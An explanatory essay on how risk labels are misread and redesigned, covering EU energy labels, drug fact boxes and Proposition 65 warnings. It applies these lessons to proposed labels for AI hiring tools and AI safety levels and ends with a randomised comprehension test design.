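The EU has required energy labels on appliances since the 1990s, with classes that originally ran from A to G. As products improved, most reached the top classes, so the EU added A+, A++ and A+++. From 2012, most new fridges had to be rated at least A+, so a shopper who bought an A+ fridge might have thought it was one of the more efficient models when it was in the lowest class on sale.

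In an experiment published by Stefanie Heinzle and Rolf Wüstenhagen in 2012, German consumers choosing between televisions gave less weight to energy efficiency when the scale had the extra plus signs than when it ran from A to G. In March 2021 the EU restored the A-to-G scale for fridges, washing machines, dishwashers and televisions. It left the top class almost empty to make room for better products and set a rule for rescaling again when too many models reach the top.

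When the energy label scale changed in 2021, a fridge could go from A+++ to C overnight without using any more electricity. Corinne Faure and colleagues had tested the new scale in an experiment with about 1,000 German households. The A to G scale made people value the top-rated fridges more, but the effect was weaker when they saw the old and new labels together. Both experiments used hypothetical purchases and took place before the change, so they don't show what shoppers have done since.

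The EU could keep the letter grades on its energy labels because they always rested on one measured quantity, the electricity a product uses for a given job. AI has few such quantities, but its labels will also have scales whose meaning shifts over time. MLCommons can change the reference behind its grades, and better methods let capable models fall below a fixed computing threshold. The EU has a published rule for when to rescale its labels, and a similar rule would work in both cases.

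### Numbers beside words

All three reforms changed several things at once, so experiments that vary one feature at a time are better evidence about design. The table lists seven choices, roughly in order of how strong the evidence is that they reduce misreading.

| Design choice | Best evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A number beside the word | Randomised experiments in many countries | Someone has to have the number, and it can look more exact than it is |
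| A separate mark for what nobody has assessed | Randomised experiments on news headlines | Almost every product needs a mark |
| Grades instead of yes or no | Randomised experiments on food, with mixed results | People apply the grade to the whole product |
| A short label with fuller text behind it | Focus groups and a user survey | Many people stop at the short label |
| Text instead of symbols | Surveys and small experiments, with mixed results | Text takes longer to read |
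| Warnings scaled to the size of the risk | A theoretical argument and a survey showing the problem | Someone has to estimate the risk |
| Comparisons with familiar risks | Very little | A comparison can seem like persuasion |

The best-tested remedy comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, uses "very likely" to mean a probability of at least 90%. In 2014 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues published a study of how people in 24 countries read sentences from its reports. People placed the probabilities much closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Their interpretations moved closer to the official ones when the sentence included the numerical range beside the words, which worked better than giving readers a separate table of definitions.

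This might fix part of the trouble with "probably carcinogenic", but only if IARC were willing to attach a probability to the word. The number would still be the probability that the agent causes cancer at all, so a reader who saw "probably carcinogenic (more than 70% likely)" could conclude even more firmly that they had a 70% chance of getting cancer. Adding a number helps only if the label makes clear what the probability refers to.

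Robinson and colleagues doubt that numbers help much, because they think nearly everyone would find it "all but impossible" to turn such information into a sound decision about risks and benefits. A 2009 study by Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, who later ran the trial on drug approval, suggests that this claim is too strong. They replaced the small print in drug advertisements with a box that gave the chances of benefit and side effects with and without each drug. Of the people who saw the box, 68% chose the better of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31% of those who saw the usual small print.

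The box worked partly because it gave readers a second figure to compare each one with. Robinson and colleagues describe a label that lacks this comparison. Since 2006, American food labels have had to list grams of trans fat, but they give no recommended daily limit because the FDA lacked the data to set one. Few shoppers know whether 2 grams is a lot, so the number serves only as a warning that the food contains something bad.

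### Marking what nobody has assessed

Gordon Pennycook and colleagues published the clearest test of the missing-label inference in 2020, using news headlines. When some false headlines carried a warning, people became more likely to believe the false headlines without one. In a second experiment, which measured willingness to share headlines, the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified. The effect disappeared, because readers could now see that nobody had checked the unmarked headlines.

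For products, this suggests a label with at least three states: assessed and over the limit, assessed and under it, and not assessed. Proposition 65 has only one mark, so a shopper can't tell an exempt product from a harmless one. Robinson and colleagues point out that natural carcinogens in food, such as the aflatoxins in peanuts, are exempt from the warning. They also note that people who avoid a restaurant's fries because of the acrylamide warning will make acrylamide when they bake potatoes at home.

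Most AI systems fall outside the EU's lists, and if every spam filter carried a "not assessed" mark, people would soon stop noticing it, as they did the old yellow alert. The mark would be more useful on products that buyers could reasonably expect to have been assessed, such as hiring or medical software.

### Grades and scaled warnings

A yes-or-no label suits a question with two answers, such as whether a law applies, while a grade suits a quantity that varies by degree. FDA's letter grades rated the strength of evidence, but people partly read them as grades of the food itself. The energy label is less prone to this mistake because it shows a property of the appliance.

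Robinson and colleagues want warnings to show how large a risk is. They object to systems that can use the same words for a cancer risk of one in a million and a risk of one in ten. They describe an older survey by Viscusi, run in Illinois, that showed people a Proposition 65 warning on a product such as breakfast cereal and asked them to place the product on a scale of risk. Of those surveyed, 35% put it between one and five packs of cigarettes, and another 44% put it between one can of diet cola sweetened with saccharin and one pack. The law's threshold for a warning is a cancer risk more than 10,000 times smaller than that of smoking.

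This is direct evidence of the odds misreading, though the question itself prompted people to think of cigarettes. Robinson and colleagues didn't test a scaled warning, so their survey shows what is wrong with the uniform warning but not whether a scaled one would work.

They also offer a way of judging any warning, which is to count how many people stop among those who would be better off stopping and among those who would be better off continuing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people would each gain 50 points of well-being by giving up a product and 900 would each lose 10.

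- A mild warning persuades 60 of the first group and 45 of the second. The gain is 3,000 points and the loss 450, a net benefit of 2,550.
- A frightening warning persuades 80 of the first group and 450 of the second. The gain is 4,000 points and the loss 4,500, so the warning does more harm than good.

The calculation leaves out the worry a warning causes people who carry on anyway, which Robinson and colleagues also count as a drawback.

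Something like the second case seems to have happened with fish. In 2001 the FDA advised pregnant women and others of childbearing age to avoid a few species high in mercury. Supermarket data showed that households in the target group bought less fish of every kind, and so got less of the healthy fats as well as less mercury. One estimate put the net loss at about $30 per household, compared with a gain of $587 if they had switched to safer species. In 2017 the government replaced the advice with a chart that sorts fish by how often to eat them. Robinson and colleagues hope the chart works better but cite no test of it.

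### Short labels with fuller text behind them

A label with a short summary above the details could serve both hurried and careful readers. FDA's *Healthcare Providers’ Use of a Concise Summary to Prescribe for Lactating Patients* reports on 25 focus groups in which 113 providers discussed invented drug labels. Each label had a headline and a few bullet points above the longer text.

The providers liked the format, and many decided from the summary alone. When they read "Potential safety concerns have been identified", several decided against an antidepressant for breastfeeding patients. After reading that the concerns came from one study of 20 women, most said they would weigh the risks and benefits for each patient. When the same headline appeared for a vaccine, several providers other than paediatricians would have advised against it or not given it, and some still felt unsure after reading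 the full text.

So the second layer corrected the first, but only for people who read it, and the moderators had made sure they did. Doctors with a waiting room full of patients would often stop at the headline, so the headline has to be accurate by itself.

Embryotox, a German website about drugs in pregnancy and breastfeeding, pairs red and green labels with detailed fact sheets. According to *Use of the Online Portal “Embryotox” in Routine Health Care*, 66.6% of 14,562 users reported that a fact sheet had changed their view of a drug's risk, and half of all users now thought the risk was lower. Even among the 188 who had read a fact sheet with a red label, about a quarter thought the drug was less risky than they had before. The survey had no comparison group, and people who look up a drug are probably already worried about it. But the results suggest that detailed information can calm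 people as well as alarm them.

Fischer and colleagues propose interactive AI labels that each reader can adjust. These would suit an engineer comparing models, but two job applicants who saw different versions of a label could not easily discuss it, and a regulator would have more versions to test.

### Symbols and familiar comparisons

The evidence on text and symbols is mixed. Most Europeans understood the flame on chemical products, but few understood the exclamation mark. Pfeuffer's comparison of text and graphic labels measured trust and price, not understanding. The pregnancy reform shows the drawback of relying on text alone, because doctors kept using the old letters, which they could remember. Symbols are probably best used to help people find the text, though Robinson and colleagues worry that the yellow triangle on the new Proposition 65 warning may only heighten fear.

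Comparisons with familiar risks are popular with officials, but there is little evidence about them. A 1988 manual for chemical plant managers, co-written by Peter Sandman, ranked types of comparison by how acceptable the public would find them. Emilie Roth and colleagues tested the ranking two years later and found that lay people's ratings didn't match it. They studied whether people found a comparison acceptable, not whether it helped them understand the risk.

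The aspartame release states its limit as 9 to 14 cans, which readers can compare with what they drink themselves. That may be why it seems more helpful than a sentence comparing an additive with cigarettes or car crashes. An equivalent for AI is hard to find, since few people know how many chatbot conversations would amount to a dose.

### The numbers AI doesn't have

The best-supported remedy is the hardest to apply to AI. A maker can measure how often a hiring tool rejects good applicants, or how often a chatbot answers a dangerous request in a test. But nobody has a base rate for AI-assisted biological attacks, so in that respect a company safety level is more like a terror alert than a fire warning.

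The invented calculation for a safety level put the extra yearly chance of a catastrophic attack without safeguards at 1 in 5,000. If the assumed chance of an attack could be ten times too high or too low, the result could be anywhere from 1 in 500 to 1 in 50,000. Printing only "1 in 5,000" on a label would therefore be false precision, but few readers would know what to do with the whole range.

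For such harms, a better choice is to leave the odds blank and say so, as FDA requires for drugs without human data. The label can still show how sure the assessors are about what they examined. The two illustrative labels below take this approach, but nobody has tested them.

### A new label for the CV-screening tool

From December 2027, EU employers that use AI to help decide whom to hire will have to tell applicants that they are subject to a "high-risk" system. Many applicants will not have seen the phrase before. Employers could instead give them this notice, which contains test results made up for this example.

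| Part of the label | Wording |
|---|---|
| Heading | AI used in hiring: special legal duties apply |
| What the maker assessed | We checked our own data, documents and quality controls against EU rules. |
| What nobody assessed | No outside body has tested this system. |
| How sure we are | We are certain that the hiring rules apply. We are less sure how often the system makes mistakes. In our test it rejected 90 of 1,000 applicants whom recruiters had shortlisted (9 in 100, likely range 7 to 11). A second recruiter rejected 80. |
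| What we must do | Manage risks, keep records, use suitable data and make it possible for a person to overrule the result. |
| What you can't conclude | The legal category doesn't show how likely the system is to treat you unfairly, or that it is safe. |

The heading leaves out the word "risk" because the law's category depends on the tool's purpose. The fuller text would still include the legal term so that an applicant could look it up. The test result has a range and a comparison, for the same reasons that made the drug box work.

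The overall figure of "9 in 100" could badly mislead older applicants. The 90 rejected applicants might include 40 of 800 younger people (5%) and 50 of 200 older ones (25%). The maker would need to publish results by age, sex and other relevant characteristics, at least in the second layer. The test also treats the recruiters' shortlist as correct, so a tool that copied their prejudices would do well on it.

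A tool that leaves the tier through the exemption also needs a label, or buyers may assume it has been found safe. The label could read: "The maker has decided that the special duties don't apply. No authority has confirmed this." The second sentence would have to be removed if an authority did check.

### A new label for a safety level

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is a good test case because the company applied its ASL-3 protections as a precaution. A label for that release might have looked like this.

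| Part of the label | Wording |
|---|---|
| Heading | Weapons safeguards switched on as a precaution (ASL-3), 22 May 2025 |
| What we assessed | Whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. |
| What this level leaves out | Medical advice, privacy, effects on children and other everyday harms. |
| How sure we are | We don't know whether the model has this ability. Our tests could not rule it out. |
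| What we must do | Under our own policy, which we can change, we must protect the model from theft and block dangerous requests. Our filters cover biological weapons only. |
| What you can't conclude | The level doesn't show how likely an attack is, or that our safeguards will stop every attempt. |

This design separates three things that "ASL-3" combines: the ability, the company's confidence that the model has it, and the protections. The psychologists gave similar advice about the terror colours. Better tests could have changed the fourth line without changing the level. Readers would also have been less likely to write that the model "has the ability" to help make a weapon.

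The date matters because Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security requirements eight days earlier. Attaching the label to a product instead of a model would also help, since Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share a model but have different safeguards.

A company has good reasons to resist some of this. A public list of what its filters don't cover could help an attacker, although Anthropic published that limit itself. Customers may also prefer a reassuring number to a paragraph of doubts, and a competitor that printed only "Level 3" might look safer. The label would still be the company's own account, so a reader could mistake it for approval unless it named any outside body that had checked the claims.

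### A test to run before release

When FDA's panel met in 2018, manufacturers had already written about 500 drug labels in the new format. Lynne Yao told the panel that FDA still didn't know whether the labels were achieving what the rule intended. An AI regulator could find out sooner whether its own labels work by testing the draft wording in a randomised experiment.

A comprehension test would first have to define what counts as a wrong answer. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* (Maxim, Mazzocchi and colleagues, 2021), a review for the EU's food safety authority, found that research on public awareness and understanding did not formally define either term. For the hiring label, the questions could check for the three misreadings.

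| Question | Answer that counts as a misreading |
|---|---|
| In your own words, what does this label tell you about the system? | Researchers code these replies, without knowing which label the person saw |
| Compared with hiring systems that don't have this label, how often does this one make mistakes? | "More often" or "less often", when the label gives no such comparison |
| Who has tested this system? | "A public authority" |
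| Another hiring system has no label. What can you conclude? | "It is safer" or "It is more dangerous" |
| What does the law require the maker to do? | "Nothing" or "Prove that the system is safe" |

The open question comes first because a list of answers gives hints, as the EU's surveys of chemical symbols suggest. The closed questions should also include "the label doesn't show this" among their answers, which is plainer than the "number >0" that puzzled students in Innsbruck.

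The regulator would assign people at random to one of four groups. The first would read a description of the tool with no label, the second would see "high-risk AI system", the third would see the new label without the test result, and the fourth would see the new label with it. Half of each group would read about a tool that rejects 3 in 100 good applicants, and the other half about one that rejects 30. If people who see the test result are equally worried about both tools, the number isn't helping them.

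The sample size depends on how small an improvement is worth detecting. Suppose that 60% of people misread the current wording and the regulator hopes to bring that down to 45%. With a 5% two-sided test and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size, the number of people needed in each group is:

[1.96 × √(2 × 0.525 × 0.475) + 0.84 × √(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55)]² ÷ 0.15² ≈ 173

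The 0.525 is the average of the two rates, the 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power. Detecting a smaller improvement, such as a fall from 60% to 55%, would take a much larger study, with about 1,530 people per group.

A study with 173 people in each group would be too small for the design above. Comparing three groups with the current wording takes three tests, each of which could produce a false result by chance, and a standard correction for this raises the number needed to 231 per group. The regulator also needs to know whether the new label makes people too trusting. If 20% of people wrongly believe that an authority has tested the tool, detecting a rise to 30% takes 392 people per group with the same correction. Four groups of 400, or 1,600 people, would be enough for both questions, compared with 7,440 people in FDA's 2007 experiment on health claims.

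It would be sensible to set the pass mark in advance, for example a fall of at least 15 points in the odds misreading with no detectable rise in the approval misreading. The sample should include job seekers, speakers of several EU languages, and journalists and legislators who will pass the label on. The regulator should repeat the survey a year after release with people who have come across the label in ordinary life. Most of the allergists in the AAAAI surveys were still using the pregnancy letters after FDA had abolished them, and an experiment on draft wording can't measure how long old habits last.
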